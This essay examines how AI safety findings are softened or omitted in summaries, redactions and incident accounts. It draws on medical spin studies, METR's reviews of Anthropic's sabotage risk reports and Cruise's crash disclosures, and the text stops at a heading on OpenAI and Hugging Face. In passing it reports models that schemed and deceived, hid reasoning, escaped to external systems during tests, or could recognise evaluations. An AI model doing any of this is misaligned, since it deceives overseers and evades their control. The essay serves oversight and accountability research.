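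AI safety reports contain many negative results. "We found no sign that the model can help build a weapon" may be a fair account of a short test, but in a summary it easily becomes "the model can't help build a weapon". This mistake can hide a danger, whereas in medicine it can deprive patients of a useful drug.

### Press releases and the news that follows

A launch post is more like a university press release than an abstract, because it comes from the organization that did the work and is meant to attract attention. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and 668 resulting news stories, looking for three kinds of exaggeration.

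| Exaggeration beyond the journal article | Press releases with it | News stories with it, after an exaggerated release | News stories with it, after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists seem to have added fairly little exaggeration. The study can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggerated stories, because some journal articles may be easy for both press officers and reporters to misread in the same way. It also uses the journal article as the standard for accuracy, although articles can contain exaggeration too.

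Exaggerated press releases didn't clearly get more news coverage. They were covered about seven percentage points more often in each category, which could be due to chance, though a gain of 20 points or more is also consistent with the data. Press releases with caveats were covered no less often than those without, but caveats were rare. If the same is true of AI, developers are giving up accuracy in their launch posts for publicity they may not get.

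*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reported that press releases overstated causal claims less after the original study of health news, though other factors may have contributed.

### Labels that disagree with the policy

The closest equivalent in software is the privacy label. Apple requires developers to fill in a short label for each App Store app, listing the kinds of data the app collects. The app's full privacy policy can run to thousands of words. In 2023 the computer scientists Akshath Jain, Norman Sadeh and colleagues analyzed more than 350,000 apps, about 30% of which had both a label and an accessible policy. Their software found at least one possible discrepancy between the label and the policy in 88% of those apps.

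The true rate is probably lower. The software predicted labels from the policies with about 91% accuracy. If it made ten independent judgments per app at that accuracy, it would report at least one false discrepancy for about 60% of apps whose label and policy agreed. Lawyers also tend to write policies broadly, to cover data that a company might collect later, so a label can be narrower than the policy and still be right. Even so, the study shows that a standard form doesn't make two versions agree if nobody checks what developers enter in it.

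### Summaries written by language models

AI developers can now have their own models draft a system card, or shorten one for customers. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) had ten models summarise scientific abstracts and articles, and checked whether each of the 4,900 summaries made a broader claim than its source, for instance by turning "patients in the trial improved" into "patients improve".

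When asked simply to summarize 100 medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o introduced a broader claim in 48 cases and a narrower one in 3. The numbers were 71 and 2 for Meta's LLaMA 3.3, and 14 and 3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One abstract reported that two particular doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were taking other drugs. LLaMA's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses and the duration, and added the word "safe".

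Short summaries by human experts in a journal for doctors were not significantly broader than the articles they described. When models summarised the same articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times higher. The experts were writing for other experts, though, and a marketing department might have overgeneralised more. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim overall, although it lowered them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Making the models' output less random reduced the odds by about three quarters.

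A broader claim isn't always false. Newer models have also replaced all ten, so these rates may not apply to the models that developers use today, but the problem hasn't gone away. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), annotators scored clinical trial summaries written by three models for several audiences, on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The models averaged 2.73 for handling statistics but only 1.55 for avoiding claims with no support in the source, and the latter score was slightly lower when they wrote for patients. Checking that a summary's numbers match the system card would therefore miss unsupported claims, the most common fault.

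Summaries may preserve formal expressions of doubt better than conversational ones. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that summarising transcripts removed conversational expressions of uncertainty and made formal ones relatively more prominent. A summary of a test might similarly omit a tester's remark to colleagues, "honestly, I'm not sure this test tells us much", but keep a routine "may".

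Models can also pass on spin that was already in the source. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave 22 models the 30 pairs of cancer abstracts that Boutron's group had prepared. Spin raised every model's rating of the treatment by more than the 0.71 points found for clinicians. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized spin with 97% accuracy when asked to look for it, but spin still swayed it more than it swayed the clinicians. The models also rewrote the abstracts in plain language for a child of about ten. Three models rated the treatments between 2.5 and 4.3 points higher when the rewrite came from the spun version. These three were susceptible to spin themselves, so the size of that effect is doubtful, but the slant clearly survived the rewriting. Prompts that warned the models about spin reduced its effect on them.

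Even a sentence copied word for word can change meaning when it reaches new readers. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how 192 laypeople and 240 scientists with graduate degrees interpreted claims such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", which don't specify how many people they apply to. Laypeople judged such claims more widely applicable and more credible than most of the scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave higher ratings still. "The model refuses harmful requests" has the same form, and a researcher may take it to mean "usually, in our tests" while a parent may take it to mean "always".

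### What researchers know about AI documentation

Most research on AI documentation measures how complete it is. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examines the documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards, the short descriptions that developers attach to models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The cards used 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

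Language models searched for public documents on 50 models and scored them, for less than $3 in total. Some leading companies, including Anthropic and xAI, scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The biggest gaps concerned deceptive behavior, made-up facts and child safety.

A developer could score highly and still publish half-truths, because the score depends on whether a topic appears in some detail, not on whether the account is accurate. Some of the weights are also odd. Red-teaming results count for only 1% of the total, while the description of the model's architecture counts for 4%, although jailbreaks count separately for 4%.

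*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with 43 requirements drawn mainly from ethics guidelines. All ten cards described the quality of the data, training or results. Six assessed the risks of using the model, and one explained what the developers had done to make the model robust and prevent harm. The sample is small, and cards for openly shared models like these are usually much shorter than the system cards of frontier companies. But five of the ten came from a pool of cards that earlier studies had praised, so the typical card may be worse.

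For frontier models, the evidence on what summaries lose is mostly expert judgment and single cases. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or lets readers tell whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They also say that developers have a lot of influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. They are arguing for independent audits and do not count how often any of this happens, but many of them have worked at AI companies or testing organisations.

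Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that the safety lab Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic explained that this version had a bug, which the company had since fixed. A summary could mislead by leaving out either the advice or the word "early". To judge an account of an outside evaluation, readers need to know which version the evaluators tested, how long they had, and whether they or the company wrote the account.

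Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in June 2025 that the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly didn't support their claims that their models lacked dangerous abilities. The models often scored well on tests of biology and hacking, and the companies usually didn't explain why such scores still indicated safety. The objection is fair when a company hasn't said in advance what score it would consider dangerous. It has less force when a company assumes its model has dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, but then the company needs evidence that its safeguards work.

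None of this research compares a large sample of AI launch posts or other public summaries with the technical reports behind them, and there may be no such study yet. It wouldn't take very much work. Sumner and colleagues needed three to four hours to code each journal article with its press release and news stories. At that rate, one person could code a hundred launch posts paired with their system cards in about ten weeks, though it might take several times longer because system cards are so long.

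### How findings change on the way

The same few changes recur whether people or language models write the summary.

| Change | Measured example | What it could look like in an AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions disappear | LLaMA's summary dropped dulaglutide's doses and the length of the trial | "Resists jailbreaks", without the testers' time limit |
| Separate figures become one | Two failed desvenlafaxine trials became one positive paper | One refusal rate for users who ask once and users who persist |
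| Uncertainty disappears | Three of 94 trial reports mentioned it in their conclusions | "Is safe" in place of "passed the tests we have" |
| Good news comes first | 12 of 71 myeloma reports stressed a secondary result | A headline about the test that the model passed |

Small changes can add up when an account is rewritten several times, even if no single writer cuts much. Suppose a qualification has an 80% chance of surviving each rewriting, from internal report to system card, from system card to launch post, and from launch post to news story. It then has a 51% chance of surviving all three.

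Some of these changes are harder than others for readers of the short version to detect. A reader who knows a little about testing may notice that a claim of safety comes with no uncertainty and ask about it, but can't tell from a pooled figure alone that it combines two separate figures.

### Evidence of intent

Nearly all of these errors favor the treatment, the university or the product, so it is natural to suspect deliberate deception. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, as they did in OpenAI's GPT-5 launch charts, where one made the new model look worse.

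The language model results weaken this inference, because they show that a summary can be badly lopsided without its writer wanting to mislead anyone. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 claims and narrowed 3, though it had no financial or career interest in doing so. It may have learned the pattern from human writing, or from training that rewarded confident answers, as Peters and Chin-Yee suggest.

Medical researchers do not assume that spin is deliberate. Boutron's group counts reporting strategies as spin "whatever their motive", and *"Spin" in wound care research* quotes a list of possible causes: "ignorance … unconscious bias, or wilful intent to deceive". The 2008 antidepressant study couldn't determine whether companies had failed to submit papers, journals had rejected them, or both.

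Two findings come closer to showing that people acted deliberately. In a preliminary survey by Sumner and colleagues, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own press releases were exaggerated. In the desvenlafaxine paper, somebody chose to use an unplanned method, though they may have had a scientific reason, since many statisticians prefer that method. Establishing intent would require evidence of what the writers knew at the time, such as earlier drafts or an internal memo like the one at Google before the *Alphabet* case.

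### From medicine to AI

The percentages from medicine shouldn't be applied to AI reports, because they depend on drug trials with null results, British universities in 2011, and journals that prefer positive findings. The direction of the errors is a better guide, because it was much the same for companies, academics and language models.

Incentives also differ. A drug company nearly always gains if its drug looks more effective, but an AI developer may want to use the same hacking test to impress investors and reassure regulators. Its summaries could then err in opposite directions for different readers, which the medical studies weren't designed to detect.

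The closest medical parallel to AI risk reporting is the reporting of side effects. There is less evidence on this, but Turner and colleagues mention that they had earlier found that reports of serious side effects in the older antidepressant trials were often incomplete and inconsistent with the FDA's information.

AI also lacks much of what made these comparisons possible. A drug trial's main outcome is fixed in advance, and the FDA knows what it is. An AI developer can run hundreds of tests, change them during training, and decide afterward which ones to describe. Researchers who compared every launch post with its system card would still be comparing documents the developer chose to publish. To repeat the antidepressant study for AI, they would need the developer's test records, or an outside reader who had seen them.

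## Redaction and the reviewer who reads both versions

At least one outside organization has read some of what an AI developer left out of its public reports. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous autonomous abilities, has reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. For two of them, it read the full text alongside the public version and published its opinion of the omissions.

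### What a gap tells a reader

Unlike a silent omission, an open redaction shows readers where a developer removed a passage, and ideally why. In the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the entry "7.7 [Appendix redacted]" comes between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. Readers can tell that Anthropic wrote an appendix and decided not to publish it, so a journalist or a regulator knows what to ask for. They can't tell how long it is, and guessing its subject from the neighboring appendices would be risky.

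A stated reason for a redaction helps the reader guess what was removed. If the reason is "public safety", the passage probably describes something that would help an attacker, which suggests that the danger or weakness is real. "Intellectual property" more often covers a training method, which may have little to do with risk. But the developer chooses the label, and a passage can contain both a trade secret and bad news.

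Suppose one risk report in ten contains a finding that would change an expert's view of the risk, and the developer always redacts such findings. It also redacts something harmless in 40% of its other reports. An expert who sees a redaction should raise her estimate that an important finding was redacted from 10% to about 22%, which is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4). If she sees no redaction, she can lower it to zero. If the developer had cut the same passages silently, her estimate would stay at 10% in both cases.

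Now suppose a reviewer reads the redacted passages, and he objects to four out of five important redactions and never to a harmless one. If he raises no objection, the reader's estimate falls to about 5%, lower than before she opened the report.

The example assumes that the developer marks every cut. A developer has a reason not to, because each mark makes readers more suspicious, while an unmarked cut raises no suspicion unless somebody discovers it. A report with no marked redactions is therefore reassuring only if someone can check for unmarked ones.

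In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic withheld one incident completely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, traced the redaction to the part about monitoring the company's internal use of its models, and worried that the incident might be worse than the ones Anthropic had described. He also noticed that Anthropic called its list of safety failures a "representative sample". Readers therefore know there were other failures, but not how many or how serious.

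### What California permits

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it must publish when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with state or federal law. In the published version, the developer must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

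The Act doesn't permit a company to redact a passage out of embarrassment or fear of a lawsuit or a fall in its share price. Trade secrecy is probably the easiest permitted ground to stretch, since a developer can argue that almost any detail of training has commercial value. If the attorney general later suspects that a company used a trade secrecy claim to hide a bad result, the company should still have the passage because of the five-year rule, but the Act doesn't require anyone to read it in the meantime.

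These rules cover only information that a developer removes from a document. If the developer leaves a finding out of the first draft, it has no redaction to mark or justify, and only the ban on misleading statements might apply to the omission.

### Anthropic's rules for its risk reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months and to aiming for as few redactions as possible. Anthropic may redact to comply with the law or with contracts, or to protect intellectual property, public safety or people's privacy. It describes these grounds as examples, so the list is looser than California's. Anthropic also has some control over whether the contractual ground applies, since it helps decide which confidentiality clauses it signs.

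Version 3.4 added a requirement to disclose that each redaction exists. Anthropic also aims to give a brief justification, but warns that this will often be "very high-level".

Before the July version, Anthropic shared unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because some information could be both material to its risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely. A misleading report would still be hard to keep quiet among 200 people, and the policy protects employees who report violations from retaliation, though they would be criticizing their own employer.

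Outside review is mandatory only when a report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important in evaluating the overall risk, so that someone who reads only the public version "could not meaningfully assess" whether she agrees with the conclusions.

The first half of that definition resembles the legal test of materiality, with a safety researcher in place of an investor. The second half makes the definition harder to meet, because a redaction that hides an important fact doesn't count if it leaves enough evidence for a researcher to form an opinion. Anthropic's chief executive, its board, the officer in charge of the policy, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (which chooses some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it) can each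 classify a report as significantly redacted, but outside researchers have no say.

A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. This happens if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress in a way that looks likely to lead to further acceleration. Being able to help design a new pathogen would not by itself make a model highly capable, so Anthropic could redact most of a report on such a model without having to show the full text to any outsider.

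In August, Anthropic judged that its models were still below the threshold. The Trust has been able to request an outside review since April, but it had not requested one for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Apart from reviews the Trust requests, Anthropic promises only to "work toward a practice" of outside review, which it calls an experiment because no established organizations or procedures exist for it.

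Anthropic chooses the reviewers, consulting its board and getting the Trust's approval. Reviewers must know how to test for dangerous abilities and how such tests can mislead. They also need reasons to be candid, which rules out teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. The reviewing organization, the people doing the review and their superiors cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and none of those people can be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone who works there.

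The reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic may redact their copy only where it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It doesn't have to wait for their opinion before it acts on the report, though it says it may require this later. It may also send different sections to different reviewers. This makes sense when one section is about pathogens and another about computer security, but both reviewers could then miss a contradiction between the two sections.

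### METR's first review

Under the policy, reviewers judge redactions by four criteria, which METR had already used in 2025:

- **Scope:** what sort of information the developer removed, and how much of it.
- **Justification:** whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons the developer gave.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weigh the developer's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in knowing.
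- **Materiality:** whether any redacted passage matters to the reviewer's own disagreements with the report.

The first test of these criteria was a pilot report on sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated this risk very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

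METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions small. They covered how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data, how one generation differs from the next, and how far some internal research had progressed. Anthropic had marked each redaction in place. METR considered it valuable to confirm this publicly, because readers could then be more confident that the redactions didn't affect the rest of the text. It accepted Anthropic's reasons for redacting, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, and thought the company had struck a reasonable balance.

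METR judged some of the redacted information to be material. Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and that Opus 4.1 was close enough to Opus 4 for the same conclusions to apply. Part of the evidence was an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4, which competitors would like to know. METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold the estimate but recommended that the company summarize what it had withheld. Readers of the final report therefore learn that METR received such an estimate, along with some details about Opus 4.1.

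A redaction can be both material and justified. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Basic* when it separated the importance of merger talks from the need to keep them secret. A reader of the public report can't check the comparison between the models, but she knows what kind of evidence supports it and that someone outside the company has seen it.

METR also asked about things that were not in the report. It gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, similar to one it had used with OpenAI. One item was that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities might be. This is a clever defense against silent omissions, because a company that knew of a problem could not confirm the statement without lying. METR could not publish the answers. It planned to compare them with what employees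 said in private interviews, but had completed only one by the time it published. That employee's account didn't differ substantially from the company's.

METR asked Anthropic for details on whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, since a model penalized for what it writes there may learn to hide its thinking. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. It then investigated further, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of the report.

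The revised answer was still incomplete. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several newer models had also received such pressure by accident, including in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, as Mowshowitz recounts. The company acknowledged that it had earlier believed it had removed almost all the causes, and then found more. Comparing a public report with what the developer knows won't show a reviewer any problem the developer has yet to discover.

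### Five redactions and a doubtful score

METR's second review concerned the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR counted five redactions, each marked with a footnote. Anthropic labeled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted these labels, though it noted that one passage was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. METR thought the fifth label, "public safety reasons", was imprecise and would have added "operational security".

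METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. None of the redacted material had much influence on METR's conclusions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it doubted that Anthropic's tests would reliably have caught a model that recognized them as tests.

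METR learned more from its conversation with Anthropic than from the redacted passages. It asked more than two dozen questions, and in one reply Anthropic told it privately that a published test of the model's abilities had methodological problems. The model had probably done worse than the reported score. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected mistakes.

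Anthropic had little to gain from this error, which made its model look more dangerous than it probably was. But anyone who read only the risk report would have trusted the score, and the company knew of a reason not to. The four criteria don't cover this problem, because Anthropic left the correction out of the report rather than redacting it. METR said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave out each thing it had shared privately, so its verdict covers only the five marked redactions.

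Other private information also affected METR's review. Anthropic argued in the report that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, that dangerous hidden goals were very unlikely. METR had private details about the changes in scale and training, as well as its own test results, and thought the changes might be too large for Opus 4.5's good behavior to offer strong assurance, though it rated this a minor issue. Anthropic also told METR that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks. Staff had then done a basic check of those tasks by hand, which largely settled METR's concern.

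The review improved the public report. Anthropic revised its text after seeing METR's draft, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see which criticisms led to changes.

### One survey in three versions

Anthropic based part of its case for Opus 4.6 on a survey in which 16 employees judged whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic described the result differently in different places.

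| Where Anthropic described the survey | What a reader learned |
|---|---|
| Sabotage risk report | None of the 16 believed the model could do it |
| System card | Five first answered that it was likely or already possible; Anthropic then followed up with them |
| Private correspondence with METR | One of those five never directly answered the question |

In March, METR criticized the sabotage report for somewhat overstating the result, because readers needed the system card to learn about the five original answers. METR wrote that all five people had changed their minds after the follow-up, but it didn't yet know about the missing answer.

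METR learned of the miscount during its third review, which covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. The company explained to METR that the fifth respondent "was clearly answering something different". That may well be right, but the respondent still hadn't said that the model fell short of the threshold, and METR (2026) listed the miscount as a significant issue. Anthropic could accurately have written that fifteen people thought the model had less than a 50% chance of meeting the threshold, some of them only after a follow-up, and that one did not directly answer.

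The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all fifteen had privately put the chance at 40%, the survey results would have looked the same. This probably matters more than the missing answer, because Anthropic used the survey as its main evidence that the risk was very low. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also gave the survey a title that might nudge employees toward ruling the ability out, and followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk.

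METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. METR agreed because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for months with no credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's rating was probably correct, but its report gave readers too little reason to believe it.

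This section of the report had no redactions for METR to comment on. It relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, most of which Anthropic had only summarized. METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate. A reader who looked only at the marked redactions would have concluded that Anthropic had withheld nothing from the section.

### How much control the developer keeps

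Anthropic chose METR, decided which documents to show it, and checked its text before publication. The pilot review went through this check unchanged. For the Opus 4.6 review, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how the two models differed in scale and training, and it disclosed the change. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of either 2026 review.

METR accepted similar terms from OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to review and approve its write-up. METR told readers about this arrangement.

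A reviewer in this position has reasons to be gentle. METR needs a developer's cooperation to see the next unredacted report, and a harsh review might end that cooperation. METR and Anthropic also work together in other ways. Mowshowitz mentions in his commentary on the August report that a METR staff member helped look for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring. That work makes METR better informed, but it could also make it harder for METR to criticize the monitoring as an outsider would.

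There are decent replies to these worries. A company needs to check that a reviewer isn't about to publish its trade secrets, and few would hand over an unredacted report otherwise. The veto was also weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic allowed METR to tell people throughout that a review was under way. If the review had then failed to appear, people could have noticed, as they can with a marked redaction. And METR did publish criticism, including that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. But METR hasn't found that the risk from these models is high, so this doesn't prove it would have been equally free to publish such a finding. METR wants companies' future checks to cover only redactions, without a veto.

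The later policy, version 3.4, is stricter on this point. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

A developer preparing material for a reviewer can find things it had overlooked. In August 2026, while assembling test transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed. Those transcripts led it to a fourth case of a model reaching external systems during a test.

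METR tried a different arrangement in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the risk of AI agents acting against their developers from inside. METR wrote the public report itself. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control, according to METR's summary (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the top that, except where noted, no additional redacted information from any company was important to its conclusions.

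That sentence helps readers a lot without revealing any secrets. It would be more useful if it also covered what the companies never showed METR, but METR has no way to vouch for that.

### Claude as a reviewer

For the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic tried a reviewer with much wider access, an instance of its model Mythos 5 that could search internal Slack channels, documents and code. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. That question covers silent omissions, which METR had left aside. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic published it with the report.

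The Next Web reports that Claude found the section candid and largely faithful but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". Claude also pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. It objected to the complete redaction of an incident it considered among the most informative about the model's alignment, and argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report anyway.

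Claude raised the obvious conflict of interest at the start of its review. A model that was hiding something would be a poor judge of whether a report on its own trustworthiness was complete. Readers also can't tell how much of the company's record it searched in 24 minutes. Its objections are more informative than its praise, because they went against the company that trained it and gave outsiders a specific question to pursue. An outside reviewer could read about the incident and say whether it could be described abstractly. As of the report's publication, Anthropic's Trust hadn't asked for an outside reviewer to do this.

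### Publishing that a finding exists

Sometimes a developer withholds an entire finding and publishes only the fact that it has one. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, is an example. It disclosed that the companies had found cryptographic weaknesses and told the US government about them, and it stated that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

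The case for withholding the details is very strong. Encryption protects bank transfers and medical records, replacing it takes years, and a published attack would be available to criminals at once. Saying nothing at all would have been safer in one respect, because people who know that a weakness exists have more reason to look for it. But it would also have given the people who maintain encryption systems no reason to hurry.

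The statement gives readers much less to go on than a marked redaction in a risk report does. They have no surrounding text to compare it with and no published opinion from an independent cryptographer who has seen the findings. Like the opinions in *Omnicare*, "no immediate threat" implies that competent people did the work behind it. Government experts may well have checked it, but the public can't see what they concluded. For some kinds of weakness, the companies could prove that a finding is real without explaining it, for instance by decrypting a test message that an outside cryptographer had prepared. That would show only that an attack works, not how soon anyone else could use one, which is the harder question.

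The case for withholding details depends partly on how long the findings stay secret. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supported careful disclosure but argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, the reason for withholding the details will weaken as other people find them, and someone who has read the findings will need to review the claim of "no immediate threat" regularly.

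## Accounts of an incident given to regulators and the public

After an accident, a company often has to say what happened before it has finished investigating. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had to do this after a crash in October 2023, and OpenAI had to do it in July 2026, when its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. Both companies' first accounts left out facts that later proved important.

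An early account can be incomplete without being misleading. Suppose a developer writes on Monday, "One of our models reached an outside server. We don't yet know whether it reached others." On Thursday the developer discovers that the model had reached three more, and reports it. Monday's readers had been told what the developer didn't yet know. If the developer had left out the second sentence, many of them would have assumed there was only one server. That sentence would have been false if its staff had already known about the other three on Monday.

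Thursday's correction also has to reach everyone who got Monday's version. If the developer told the public in a blog post and a regulator by phone, correcting only the post isn't enough, because the regulator may never see it. American securities law requires part of this. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine Co.* (1995), a federal appeals court explained that a company must correct a statement within a reasonable time if it believed the statement when making it but later learns that it was untrue at the time. Courts agree less about whether a company must update a statement that was accurate when made but no longer is.

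### The crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

Within hours, Cruise published a statement that described the other driver and said its own car had "braked aggressively to minimize the impact". The statement didn't mention the dragging. Cruise also showed reporters a video that ended before the car moved again.

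| Date in 2023 | Audience | What Cruise gave them | Was the dragging included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 October | Public and press | Written statement; shortened video | No |
| 3 October | San Francisco officials | Briefings with video | Not in words |
| 3 October | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency | Call with video; written crash report | Not in words, and not in the report |
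| 3 October | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Meeting with video | Not in words |
| 3 October | California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services | Phone call | No |
| 13 October | DMV | Full video, after the DMV asked for it | In the footage |
| 19 October | Utilities commission | Full video | In the footage |
| 24 October | Public | Detailed blog post | Yes |

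The overnight statement may have been honest when Cruise published it, since the people who wrote it apparently didn't know about the dragging. By morning, Cruise no longer had that excuse. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise still kept giving the press the same story. The public got the full story three weeks later, on the day the DMV suspended the company's permits to run driverless cars.

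### Showing a video and stating a fact

In the meetings, Cruise's staff planned to play the video without describing what it showed. They had footage of everything that mattered, and just playing it may have felt more open.

A person who has just heard that another driver caused a crash will concentrate on the impact when watching the video for the first time. In this video the most important part came after the impact, when the car had stopped and the clip might have seemed to be over. Cruise also had internet trouble during the calls, which Quinn Emanuel thought had probably kept officials from seeing the full video clearly.

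Cruise and the DMV disagreed about what the company had shown officials. The DMV said the footage had stopped at the car's first halt and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency, while Cruise said it had played the whole video. If Cruise had said, "The car then dragged her about 20 feet," officials would have heard it even if the video froze, and someone would have written it down. Sending that sentence in an email would also have prevented the dispute.

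A company is responsible for a statement in a way that it isn't for footage. Cruise would have lied if it had said that the car stopped and stayed put. Its staff instead played a video without mentioning how it ended, which left the officials to find the worst fact themselves. An AI developer could do the same by giving a regulator thousands of test transcripts without pointing out the three that alarmed its own researchers.

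### Intent and penalties

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reported in January 2024 that the evidence did not show Cruise's leaders or staff had set out to deceive regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward government. Early news reports had wrongly suggested that Cruise's car caused the first collision, and the company became so intent on correcting them that it left out what its car did next.

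Cruise had hired the firm, which is a reason for caution, though a firm trying to please its client is unlikely to have written most of that report. The finding about intent looks weaker since November 2024, when Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false crash report with NHTSA to influence a federal investigation. The prosecutors promised to drop the charge if Cruise kept to the agreement's terms. Cruise's failures in its meetings may have been unintentional, and it may still have known the crash report was false when it filed it.

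Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 under the agreement with prosecutors and $112,500 to the utilities commission, a little over $2.1 million in all. It lost far more from the suspension. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and it dismissed nine other executives in December. A year later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, also citing commercial reasons. Cruise's software caused the dragging, but much of the damage to the company resulted from its accounts of the incident.

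### Hugging Face: what OpenAI told whom

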